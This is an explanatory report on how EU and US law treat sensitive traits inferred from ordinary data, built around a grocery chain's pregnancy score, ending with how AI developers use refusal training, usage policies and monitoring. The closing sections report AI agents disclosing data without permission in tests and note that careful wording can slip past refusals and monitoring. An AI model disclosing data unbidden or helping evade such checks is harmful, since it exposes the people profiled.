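
### What Article 9 forbids

Article 9(1) of the GDPR bans the processing of personal data "revealing" someone's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership. It also bans the processing of genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data "concerning" a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation.

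Article 9(2) has ten exceptions. A retailer would usually need the first, explicit consent. The others cover employment and social security law, emergencies in which the person cannot consent, membership records of bodies such as churches and unions, data people have clearly made public themselves, legal claims, substantial public interests set out in law, health care, public health, and research or archiving.

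A company can often process ordinary personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interests," provided the person's own interests do not outweigh them. Article 9 has no such exception for special category data. If the loyalty record is ordinary data, the grocery chain can argue that its interest in selling more groceries justifies analyzing it, but if the record is special category data, the chain must first get each member's explicit consent.

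### A partner's name

The leading case is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. It concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people who ran publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, including those of a spouse or partner. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online. OT, who ran such an organization, did not file a declaration and challenged the commission's decision against him. A court in Vilnius referred the case to the Court of Justice.

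If a man declares a partner with a man's name, anyone who reads the declaration can infer his sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court had to decide whether Article 9 covers data that reveals a trait only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

The Court held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data, although the wording of Article 9 could support a narrower reading. Article 9 covers data "concerning" sexual orientation, which seems to require a closer link than data "revealing" a trait. The Court rejected this distinction because the GDPR's definition of "data concerning health" itself uses the word "reveal". It also found that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of Article 9, which is to give people extra protection where processing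 could seriously interfere with their private lives. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a law firm's commentary, describes the ruling as a very broad interpretation of the GDPR.

The Court dealt with data minimization separately. Only data that helps to prevent corruption could be published, and the partner's name seemed to go beyond that. The declaration could instead say "spouse" or "partner" and list that person's relevant interests. The Court also saw no strict need to publish every transaction above €3,000. The commission argued that it lacked the staff to check all the declarations itself, but the Court did not accept this as a justification.

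Minimization worked well in this case because a single field contained almost all the evidence of sexual orientation. In the loyalty record, by contrast, the evidence of pregnancy is spread over several products.

When the Court weighed the benefits of publication against the harm to privacy, it also noted that combining the published details could give "a particularly detailed picture" of someone's private life. Before publishing personal data, a government therefore has to consider what people could infer from it, even if each item looks harmless.

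### Later rulings

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court applied the same approach to online tracking. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop linking people's activity on other websites and apps to their Facebook accounts without consent. The Court held that this linking involves special category data if it can reveal a listed trait, as visits to a gay dating site might. This applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

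*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) is closer to the grocery example. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for not getting customers' consent to process health data. The Advocate General, who advises the Court on cases, thought the orders revealed too little to count as health data, because people also buy such medicines for others or to keep at home. The Court held that the orders were health data because they link an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses, even if the customer is only probably the one who will take it.

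On the same day, the Court ruled in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) that minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. In January 2025, it ruled in *Mousse* (C-394/23) that a railway company did not need to know whether its customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets.

In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, an anonymous online advertisement presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court treated the advertisement as sensitive data about her even though it was false, and held that the website's operator had to identify advertisements containing such data before publishing them.

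National courts have taken a similar approach. The privacy group noyb reports in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) that Grindr, a gay dating app, argued that using the app did not reveal a person's sexual orientation because women and straight people could download it too. Norwegian courts rejected this argument after five years of litigation.

Under these rulings, a pregnancy score that the grocery chain saves beside a member's name is almost certainly special category data, even if the score is wrong, because pregnancy is part of her physical health. The purchase list is harder to classify, because *Lindenapotheke* was about medicines, which have stated medical uses that unscented lotion and decaffeinated coffee lack. If the chain also sells painkillers, the ruling probably covers those entries, and the chain would be wise to keep them out of the loyalty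 record.

### If almost any data can reveal a trait

A broad reading of "reveal" is hard to apply once models can infer sensitive traits from ordinary data. Hannah Ruschemeier, a law professor, writes in Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025) that "in the age of AI, everything can become relevant". A surname is evidence of ethnicity, and a neighborhood can be evidence of religion. If Article 9 covered all such data, a plumber would need explicit consent or another exception to keep a list of customers' names and addresses.

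Nobody applies the law this way, and the rulings do not clearly require it. In the Meta case, the Court left the German court to decide whether the collected data allowed someone to learn a listed trait, but did not specify how strong the evidence had to be.

Three limits could keep Article 9 from covering everything. The first is intent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, applied this limit in its video surveillance guidelines, adopted before the *OT* ruling. Under those guidelines, footage of someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair is not special category data by itself, but it becomes special category data if the camera's operator uses it to deduce something about the person's health.

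Another possible limit is how certain the inference is. The ICO, the UK regulator, asks whether an organization can infer the trait with reasonable certainty. Data that supports only an educated guess is not special category data, unless the organization deliberately makes the guess in order to treat the person differently. The UK can diverge from EU law here because, as Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) notes, the *OT* ruling came after Brexit.

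The third is context, meaning who holds the data, how much they have and what they can do with it. Ruschemeier gives the example of a restaurant delivering food to a psychiatric hospital. The restaurant has one address and no interest in the customer's health, and she considers it unhelpful to treat the restaurant the same as Meta or Google, which build extensive health profiles.

In the grocery example, a member who makes all four purchases has a 60% chance of being pregnant. Without the magnesium supplement, the chance is 27%. The table shows whether Article 9 would apply under each approach.

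| What the chain does | Intent alone | Certainty alone | EU rulings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four purchases to award points | No | Arguable | Unsettled |
| Keeps the three purchases without the supplement | No | Probably not | Unsettled |
| Saves a pregnancy score of 60% to choose coupons | Yes | Arguable | Almost certainly |
| Saves a pregnancy score of 27% to choose coupons | Yes | Probably not | Probably |

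The intent test gives sensible results in all four rows, and the ICO would reach the same result for both scores because it combines the two tests. But the intent test does not account for breaches or resale. The chain may not care who is pregnant, but the thief or data broker who gets the list does. The chain's intentions can also change years after it collected the data. The test is also hard to reconcile with the Meta ruling, which held that a company's aim does not matter.

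A test based on certainty gives people less protection when the model is less reliable, although wrong guesses can harm people too. It also makes a record's legal status depend on the state of technology. If a weak model can produce only a 27% estimate from the four purchases and a better one reaches 60%, the same record might become special category data without anyone changing it.

A test based on context would probably distinguish the chain, which has years of purchase records and access to a capable model, from a corner shop with a box of paper receipts. But a small shop can now use the same model for a few cents. The test also makes it harder for a business to know in advance which rules apply to it.

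### Can a person see and correct an inference?

A member of the loyalty program can ask the chain for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The copy should include the pregnancy score. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. The separate right to take one's data to another company covers only data the person provided.

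Correcting an inference is harder. If the chain has recorded her as pregnant and she is not, Article 16 gives her the right to have the record corrected. But if it has recorded "pregnancy: 60%", the chain can reply that 60% of members with her purchases are pregnant, so the score is accurate. European regulators gave a similar example in guidelines on profiling that they adopted in 2018. A doctor's computer puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile is not necessarily wrong if the patient never gets heart disease, though the patient can add a statement to it. (The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" to go further.)

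The right to object is often more useful. If a member objects to direct marketing, the chain has to stop using her data for it and for any related profiling. She doesn't need to prove that the score is wrong or tell the chain whether she is pregnant. But she has to know or suspect that the chain is profiling her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough. One option was to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

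The company could not refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It would have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

This right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a contract. Choosing which coupons to mail would not usually qualify. The member might therefore see the 60% pregnancy score the chain gave her but have no right to learn that the magnesium supplement contributed most to it.

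Regulators can also act on inferences themselves. The Austrian postal service used location and other data to estimate which party people were likely to vote for, then sold addresses for political advertising. According to noyb, it ultimately had to pay a €16 million penalty.

### The AI Act's ban on some biometric inferences

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individual people by sexual orientation, sex life, race, politics, union membership, or religious or philosophical belief. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

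The ban restricts the inference but not the data itself. A dating website can store its members' photographs, but it can't run a classifier on them to work out who is gay. This avoids having to decide whether every photograph is special category data because a model could infer something sensitive from it. Members' consent doesn't make the classifier legal, since the ban has no exception for consent.

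However, the ban is narrow. Health is not on its list, so it would not cover a camera system that guesses which shoppers are pregnant from their appearance, though the GDPR would. The ban also exempts the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some uses by law enforcement. Because it covers only biometric data, it does not apply to inferences from purchases, posts or browsing histories. The AI Act therefore prohibits the chain from inferring a member's religion from her photograph but not from her groceries, where only the GDPR applies.

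### The draft that would have excluded inferences

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A draft leaked earlier that month would have largely reversed the *OT* ruling. Under the draft, Article 9 would have protected most of the listed traits only if the data "directly reveals" them about a specific person. Genetic and biometric data would have kept their existing protection.

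According to the draft's explanation, reproduced by noyb, data does not pose a significant risk if someone can learn the trait only by comparing, cross-referencing or deducing, or if the sensitive information would not concern a specific person "with certainty". The pregnancy score would have lost protection on both grounds, because the chain deduces it and it is only 60% certain. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* contrasts the statement "I am Muslim", which would have stayed protected, with a pattern of visits to a health clinic, which would not.

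noyb pointed out that someone who announced a cancer diagnosis would have had more protection than someone who kept it secret and whose illness a company deduced. It also described a woman who lost her baby during pregnancy. She had never posted about being pregnant, but advertising systems deduced it and kept showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been. Ruschemeier made a related argument about competition. The change would not help small care providers, which need to process stated health data, while companies like Meta and Google can simply infer what they want to know.

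The case for the draft is that it would have given businesses a clear rule. A company could have checked whether its records stated a listed trait, without guessing what a model might infer from them. Articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR, which require data minimization and a legal basis, would still have applied to the other records. But the draft would have achieved this clarity by leaving out most of the cases that people complain about. noyb says it has hardly ever seen a dispute over data that directly stated a sensitive trait.

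The Commission dropped a planned change to the GDPR's definition of sensitive data before publishing its proposal on November 19 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Article 9 therefore still covers data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. Anu Talus, the chair of the EDPB, was "quite relieved" that the change was dropped (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

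### Sensitive data in AI training

The published proposal contained a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. A developer that copies a large part of the web will collect posts about people's illnesses and religions, even if it doesn't want them. According to the Council of the EU's summary for member states, the exception would apply only if the developer does not aim to process special category data but some remains anyway.

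The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. The conditions it attached, described in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), require a company that finds such data to delete it. If deletion is not technically possible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and not pass it to third parties.

The *OT* ruling makes it hard to define what a developer must delete. A developer can search for posts that state a diagnosis, but it cannot find and remove everything from which a model could infer one. The exception also does little to prevent inferences. A model could learn which purchases go with pregnancy from parenting advice that names no one, even if the developer deleted every stated pregnancy from the training data. But the exception would not help the grocery chain, because an analyst who asks a model whether a member is pregnant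 aims to process health data.

A separate new provision, Article 88bis, would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Commission's AI provisions are needed to settle questions that the EDPB deliberately left open.

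After the vote, noyb called the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the text would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights, including the rights of people who have never used an AI service. According to KIberblick, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and people could still object, because the new article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests. The text supports this reading, but companies could take the new article as a sign that the balance will usually favor them.

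noyb and Ruschemeier criticized the leaked version of the Article 9 exception for favoring one technology. Ruschemeier observed that it could allow an AI system to process sensitive data while a simpler algorithm used in medical research still needed consent. The word "operation" makes this problem worse because it could extend the exception from training a model to using one.

To check whether an AI system treats ethnic groups equally, its developer may need to know people's ethnicity. The part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act was designed to let more companies use special category data for such checks. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor recommended allowing this only where strictly necessary and where the potential harm from bias is serious enough. That part of the Omnibus has been in force since July 2026.

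### What could still change

The Council also dropped the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states had opposed it since February 2026. But a new Article 25a on pseudonymized data keeps part of the idea. KIberblick explains that such data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in it, though it would become personal data again if that party passed it to someone who can identify them.

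Suppose the chain replaces its members' names with codes and sells their purchase lists to an analytics company that has no way to identify the members. The chain would still be processing personal data, but the analytics company would not, so Article 9 would not stop it from estimating which codes belonged to pregnant women. If it sent those estimates back to the chain, which can look up the codes, they would become personal data. A company that analyzed the lists on the chain's behalf would be subject to the GDPR throughout.

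The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to personal data. Depending on the final wording, this could make it harder for people to find out what companies have inferred about them.

According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the package's likely effects first and thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

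The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the opposing camps were still far apart. The current GDPR and the Court's rulings continue to apply until Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text and the changes take effect.

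## How does United States law treat inferred data?

As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal privacy statute like the GDPR, only laws that cover particular industries. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), for example, governs health care providers and insurers, so it does not stop a grocery chain from guessing which shoppers are pregnant. Whether another law prevents this depends largely on where the shopper lives.

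House Republicans proposed a general privacy law, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB8413* (2026), lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. ITIF, a think tank that favors the bill, still expected any federal privacy bill to face an "uphill battle" in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026).

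The bill's minimization rule, worded much like the GDPR's, would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company has disclosed. At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that companies could keep collecting whatever they liked as long as they listed it in a privacy policy that few people read. A grocery chain that disclosed "personalized offers" as a purpose could probably keep a record of every purchase. The bill would require consent for processing sensitive data, but would override state laws on the same subjects, including stricter ones.

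### What most state laws require

Twenty-four states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Four of them did so in 2026. Those laws take effect in January 2027 in Louisiana and Oklahoma, May 2027 in Alabama and January 2028 in Vermont (Venable, *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update*, 2026).

Most of the 24 laws let people see, correct and delete their data and refuse its sale. Most also require companies to get a person's permission before collecting or using sensitive data. Usually only state attorneys general can enforce the laws. All except California's generally exempt data about people acting as employees or job applicants. An employer who infers an applicant's pregnancy from her grocery record may therefore fall outside most of these laws, although federal law has banned pregnancy discrimination in hiring since 1978.

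State privacy laws differ on whether sensitive data includes inferences. Virginia's 2021 law, which many states used as a model, protects data "revealing" religious beliefs, sexual orientation or a health "diagnosis". An inferred 60% chance of pregnancy would be hard to call a diagnosis. Courts have had few opportunities to decide how much "revealing" covers, because individuals generally cannot sue under these laws. Since July 2025, Virginia's separate consumer protection law has required companies to get consent before they obtain or sell information about pregnancy and other reproductive health matters, including information they infer from other data.

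### California: a right to see the score

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer". Kevin Kiley, a state legislator, asked the Attorney General's office whether people could demand to see inferences a company had made itself. In his letter, he raised the argument that a company does not "collect" something it worked out internally.

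In *Opinion No. 20-303*, Bonta and Lee (2022) rejected that argument. The Act gives people a right to information a business has collected *about* them, which is broader than information collected *from* them. A business must disclose an inference if it drew the inference from any kind of information listed in the Act, such as purchase history, and used the inference to build a profile. If a shop looks up a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a package and then deletes it, the shop has made an inference but need not disclose it, because it did not build a profile. If a business infers something from public records, it must disclose the inference even though it need not disclose the records.

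Businesses had warned that such disclosures would expose trade secrets. Bonta and Lee answer that a company can disclose its inferences about a person while keeping its algorithm secret. A company that withholds an inference as a trade secret must prove that the inference is one. The opinion does not bind courts, but they usually give such opinions weight.

The member of the grocery loyalty program could therefore make the chain show her the entry "pregnancy: 60%", but she might not be able to make it delete the entry. The Act's right to deletion covers information a business collected *from* the consumer, and the chain calculated the score itself. She could have her purchase records deleted, but the chain might still keep a score it had already saved.

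California does not generally require the chain to get her consent in advance. Instead, she can direct a business to limit how it uses her sensitive personal information, according to the legislative digest in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB947* (2023). That right applies only when the business uses the information to infer something about her. This condition resembles the intent test that European regulators applied to video surveillance.

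### Washington and Colorado: consent before the inference

Washington has the most direct rule on inferred health data, although it is not among the 24 states. The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company that predicts a health condition has collected health data, even if it never asked a health question. The Act covers health information that a company derives from "nonhealth information", by machine learning or any other means.

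A company needs a person's consent for a specified purpose before collecting health data in this sense, unless the data is necessary to provide something the person requested. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent. The Act covers small businesses as well as large ones, and people can sue over violations.

*Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy*, guidance from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, applies the Act to the Target story. A retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" is protected health data even though the retailer inferred it from ordinary purchases, but a record that someone bought toilet paper or deodorant is not. Purchases of non-prescription medicines are also outside the Act until a company infers something about the buyer's health from them. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, treated orders for such medicines as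 health data from the start.

In Washington, the grocery chain could therefore keep its purchase lists but would need consent to compute a pregnancy score. It might argue that it needs the score to provide the personalized coupons members requested, but it can choose coupons without predicting who is pregnant. The Act does not specify how certain a prediction must be, so even a score of 27% would probably need consent.

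This approach avoids treating every shopping list as health data. But like Europe's intent test, it gives no extra protection to a list that nobody has analyzed yet. The Act also covers only health, and Washington has no general privacy law, so the chain could infer a member's religion from the same purchases without asking her.

Colorado's privacy rules, in force since 2023, cover more traits. They define "sensitive data inferences" as inferences a company uses to indicate someone's health condition, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or citizenship, among other traits. The company needs consent for these, but it can skip consent for anyone over 13 if its purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and it deletes both the data and the inference within 24 hours, shares them with nobody and uses them for nothing else. The chain would therefore need consent to save a pregnancy score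 for next month's coupons.

Colorado has also added precise location to its list of sensitive data, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *2026 Privacy Compliance Uplifts and Enforcement Risks*. The change protects location data whether or not anyone infers anything from it.

### Maryland: consent is not enough

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026. A company may collect, process or share sensitive data only if doing so is "strictly necessary" for a specific product or service that the consumer requested. This requirement applies even if the consumer consents. The Act also bans the sale of sensitive data altogether. Representative Frank Pallone told the House hearing that the SECURE Data Act would override this ban, among other protections.

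For other personal data, Maryland lets a company collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide what the consumer requested. Under the GDPR, necessity depends on the purpose the company states. In Maryland, if a member joined the loyalty program only to earn points, the chain would struggle to justify keeping a list of products, even if its privacy policy mentioned market research.

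The Act's definition of health data depends on use, as Washington's does. It covers personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health status. Under this definition, the lotion and magnesium supplement purchases are ordinary data when the chain uses them to count points, but health data when it uses them to look for pregnancies. The prediction might be lawful if a member signed up for a service that needed it, but the chain doesn't need it to offer ordinary coupons.

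Connecticut has also moved toward wider protection. One set of amendments to its privacy law took effect on July 1, 2026, and another on October 1, according to a running chart by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank. The July amendments give people an explicit right to see the inferences a company has drawn from their data, and they extend the law to many smaller companies that handle sensitive data.

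The table applies four of the state laws to the grocery chain.

| State | Purchase list | Saved pregnancy score | Does the chain need the member's consent to make the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Personal information | Personal information, probably sensitive | No, but she can ask to see it and limit its use |
| Colorado | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive data | Yes |
| Washington | Outside the Act until the chain uses it to infer health | Health data | Yes, unless she requested something that requires the score |
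| Maryland | Ordinary data until the chain uses it to infer health | Sensitive data | Consent is not enough; the score must be strictly necessary for something she requested |

In all four states, the consent or request that matters is the member's own. None of these laws requires the chain to get consent from the thousands of other shoppers whose purchases it used to train the model on what pregnant women buy, at least if the training records no longer identify those shoppers.

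### Maryland's ban on personalized food prices

Since October 1, 2026, Maryland has also banned food retailers from using personal data to set prices. If the chain charged members with high pregnancy scores more for prenatal vitamins, the ban would apply whether or not the scores were right, and whether the chain inferred the pregnancy from purchases or from a photograph. Nobody would have to decide whether a shopping list reveals anything about health.

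The pricing ban restricts how a chain uses data, so the chain can still keep the purchase list and make the prediction, and hackers could still steal that prediction. Coupons complicate the rule, because a member who gets 20% off unscented lotion pays less than one who does not. Where retailers can still personalize discounts, a chain could raise the shelf price for everyone and give coupons only to selected shoppers, which would have much the same effect as personalized prices.

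### Location data that implies health or religion

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even in states without privacy laws, because the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide. Its main cases about sensitive inferences involve phone location data. In 2022, the FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho data broker, for selling location data from hundreds of millions of devices. Buyers could use the data to trace people to reproductive health clinics, churches, domestic violence shelters and addiction recovery centers.

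A federal judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against Kochava in May 2023 but let the agency revise it, and in February 2024 allowed the revised case to continue. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, the court accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury under the FTC Act. Likely harm was enough, so the FTC did not have to identify someone whom Kochava's data had already harmed.

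The FTC announced a settlement with Kochava on May 4, 2026, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The court's version, *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2026), has a filing date of June 25. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars Kochava and its subsidiary from selling or sharing precise location data linked to medical facilities, religious organizations, schools and childcare providers, certain shelters, or military and federal law enforcement sites. The only exception is when the companies deal directly with the person, the person has consented, and the data is used for something the person requested. The subsidiary must check its list of sensitive places every three months.

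In effect, the order requires a list of known proxies. That is practical for buildings, since a cancer clinic obviously reveals something about its visitors. But a phone that stays at home from Friday evening to Saturday night every week may suggest that its owner observes Shabbat, and a home is not on the list. A similar list for groceries would be much harder to write.

The Yale Journal on Regulation article, written by former federal officials, criticizes the Kochava order for restricting sales without generally banning the use of sensitive location data. The FTC's 2024 order against another broker, X-Mode, did restrict use, and it covered union offices and ethnic associations, which the Kochava order leaves out. Under the Kochava order, a broker could still group people by religion and use those groups in its own advertising system.

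The FTC order narrows this gap somewhat. It requires the companies to check that people consented to the collection and use of location data bought from suppliers, and to stop using data if they cannot confirm consent. But someone who tapped "allow" in a weather app may have given consent that passes this check without expecting anyone to infer their religion.

The FTC's case against Gravy Analytics went further, challenging the sale of both location data and Gravy's lists of people sorted by health and religion. The FTC finalized its order in January 2025, shortly after news of the breach. The order bans Gravy from selling or using sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

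Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman that month, had supported much of the case but dissented from the part about sorting people by sensitive traits. He argued that the FTC Act can require consent for collecting and selling data but does not limit how a company analyzes data it acquired lawfully. The Kochava order focuses on sales, which is consistent with that view.

These orders bind only the companies they name, so the grocery chain does not have to follow them. If the chain sold pregnancy scores without consent, the FTC could use the reasoning that survived in the Kochava case. The FTC would have a harder case if the chain used the scores only to choose its own coupons. It would have to show that this use was likely to cause substantial injury that shoppers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury.

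### Is analyzing data a form of speech?

American laws on inference face a free speech objection that has no close equivalent in Europe. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a Vermont law about records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Drug companies used these records to tailor their sales pitches. The law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Researchers and others could still obtain them.

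The Court struck down the law by six votes to three. It reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Vermont had singled out marketers because it disliked their message. An opponent of the Washington Act could argue that a pregnancy score is also newly created information, and that a state cannot stop the chain from drawing conclusions from a purchase list it lawfully holds, any more than it could stop a cashier from noticing what a customer buys. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer has argued more generally that the First Amendment should protect the use of data to create knowledge.

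Defenders of privacy laws, such as the legal scholar Neil Richards, read *Sorrell* more narrowly. The Court objected to Vermont's law because it was selective, and suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does, would be easier to defend. Unlike a shopper's pregnancy score, the records also described professional decisions rather than private life. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer considered the law ordinary commercial regulation.

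An Illinois court gave some support to the narrower reading in 2021, when Clearview claimed a free-speech right to extract faceprints from public photographs. The judge accepted that the First Amendment applied but refused to dismiss the case, because the state's consent requirement served an important privacy interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The case is relevant to inferred data because Clearview had also created sensitive data from material that anyone could see. But a state trial court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the comparison is imperfect because a pregnancy score is an opinion about a person, not a way to identify them.

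The Washington Act is less selective than Vermont's law because it covers employers, insurers and advertisers. A challenger could still object that it singles out health and exempts some research. Its consent rule would not guarantee that it survives, since Vermont's law also allowed marketing uses if the doctor agreed. Maryland's pricing ban is probably safer because it regulates what a shop charges, and the Court in *Sorrell* accepted that states can regulate commercial conduct even when this incidentally burdens speech.

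## Can developers stop general-purpose models from drawing these inferences?

Privacy laws mostly bind the organization that holds the data, such as the grocery chain. The model's developer could also act, because the chain's analyst probably uses the model through the developer's servers and under its terms of use. The developer could train the model to refuse requests to guess a sensitive trait. It could also try to stop the model from silently relying on such guesses, for example when giving career advice, or try to build a model that can't make these guesses at all.

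### Training a model to refuse

In 2023, models rarely refused to infer personal traits. When Staab and colleagues asked nine models to infer Reddit users' traits, Meta's and OpenAI's models never refused, Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. Developers had trained these models to avoid offensive or dangerous answers but had paid little attention to what the models might infer about people.

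A year later, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse some requests to infer traits from a person's voice and to answer others cautiously. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's safety tests, bases the distinction on whether a recording alone could plausibly establish the trait. The model should refuse to guess a speaker's religion, politics or sexual orientation, but it should answer a question about accent cautiously, for example by saying that the speaker sounds British. Training raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 84%. That score counts both wrongful guesses and wrongful refusals as errors, so it doesn't show how often the model still guessed someone's religion.

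OpenAI's rule is better at preventing prejudice than at protecting privacy. It blocks guesses that have little basis and allows well-founded ones, which reveal more about a person. A pregnancy estimate from four purchases has a reasonable statistical basis, so a similar rule for text might let the model say that the shopper "may be pregnant".

More recent test results provide little information about this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, covers subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual content, but lists no test of whether the model infers sensitive traits. OpenAI does test whether its agents disclose data without permission. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did so in 4.3% of deliberately difficult workplace tasks, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test like this would not count a pregnancy estimate as an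 unauthorized disclosure if an authorized analyst had requested it.

Developers can train models to reliably refuse harmful requests on some subjects. In a biology test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious requests and wrongly refused only about 2% of harmless ones. Requests about personal traits are harder to sort because the same words can be harmless or invasive depending on who is asking, which the model often can't verify. "Could she be pregnant?" is a normal question from a nurse, but not from an employer reading a job applicant's grocery record.

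### What usage policies forbid

Developers also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban classifying individuals by their social behavior, personal traits or biometric data, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. The grocery chain would probably break this rule by asking the model which members are pregnant. The rule's literal wording might also cover the nurse's question, though OpenAI probably didn't intend that. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its rules.

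Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using the company's models in systems that infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data, much like the EU's AI Act. It has no explicit rule against inferring these traits from purchases or ordinary text. A general rule against misusing health data, or collecting it without permission, might cover the pregnancy score. The policy also restricts building profiles of people for sale without their agreement, but only if the profiles serve another prohibited use.

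Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists using personal data without "legally-required consent" as an example of a prohibited use, so the rule's effect depends on local law. It would forbid the pregnancy score in Washington if the chain had not obtained the consent required there, but it would add little in California, where the chain generally does not need advance consent.

Radway and colleagues point out another weakness in Google's rule. Apps like Priva-See, their smartphone experiment, get consent to read a user's photos and calendar, but the user may not realize that this also lets the app infer a medical condition. The researchers recommend that usage policies explicitly prohibit privacy-invasive inferences, as OpenAI's now largely does.

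A written rule has little effect unless the developer can detect violations. Anthropic monitors how people use its models and may warn, limit or suspend those who break its rules. That could stop a company that openly asks for thousands of pregnancy scores, but is less likely to stop one that words its requests more carefully.

### Requests that refusals miss

The chain's analyst can get a similar result without mentioning pregnancy. Suppose the analyst asks a model to choose the ten coupons each member is most likely to use, and the model chooses newborn diapers for the member who bought all four products. The model has acted on an estimate that she is pregnant, but the request and the answer look like ordinary marketing. A developer that blocked every such request would also block a lot of legitimate work.

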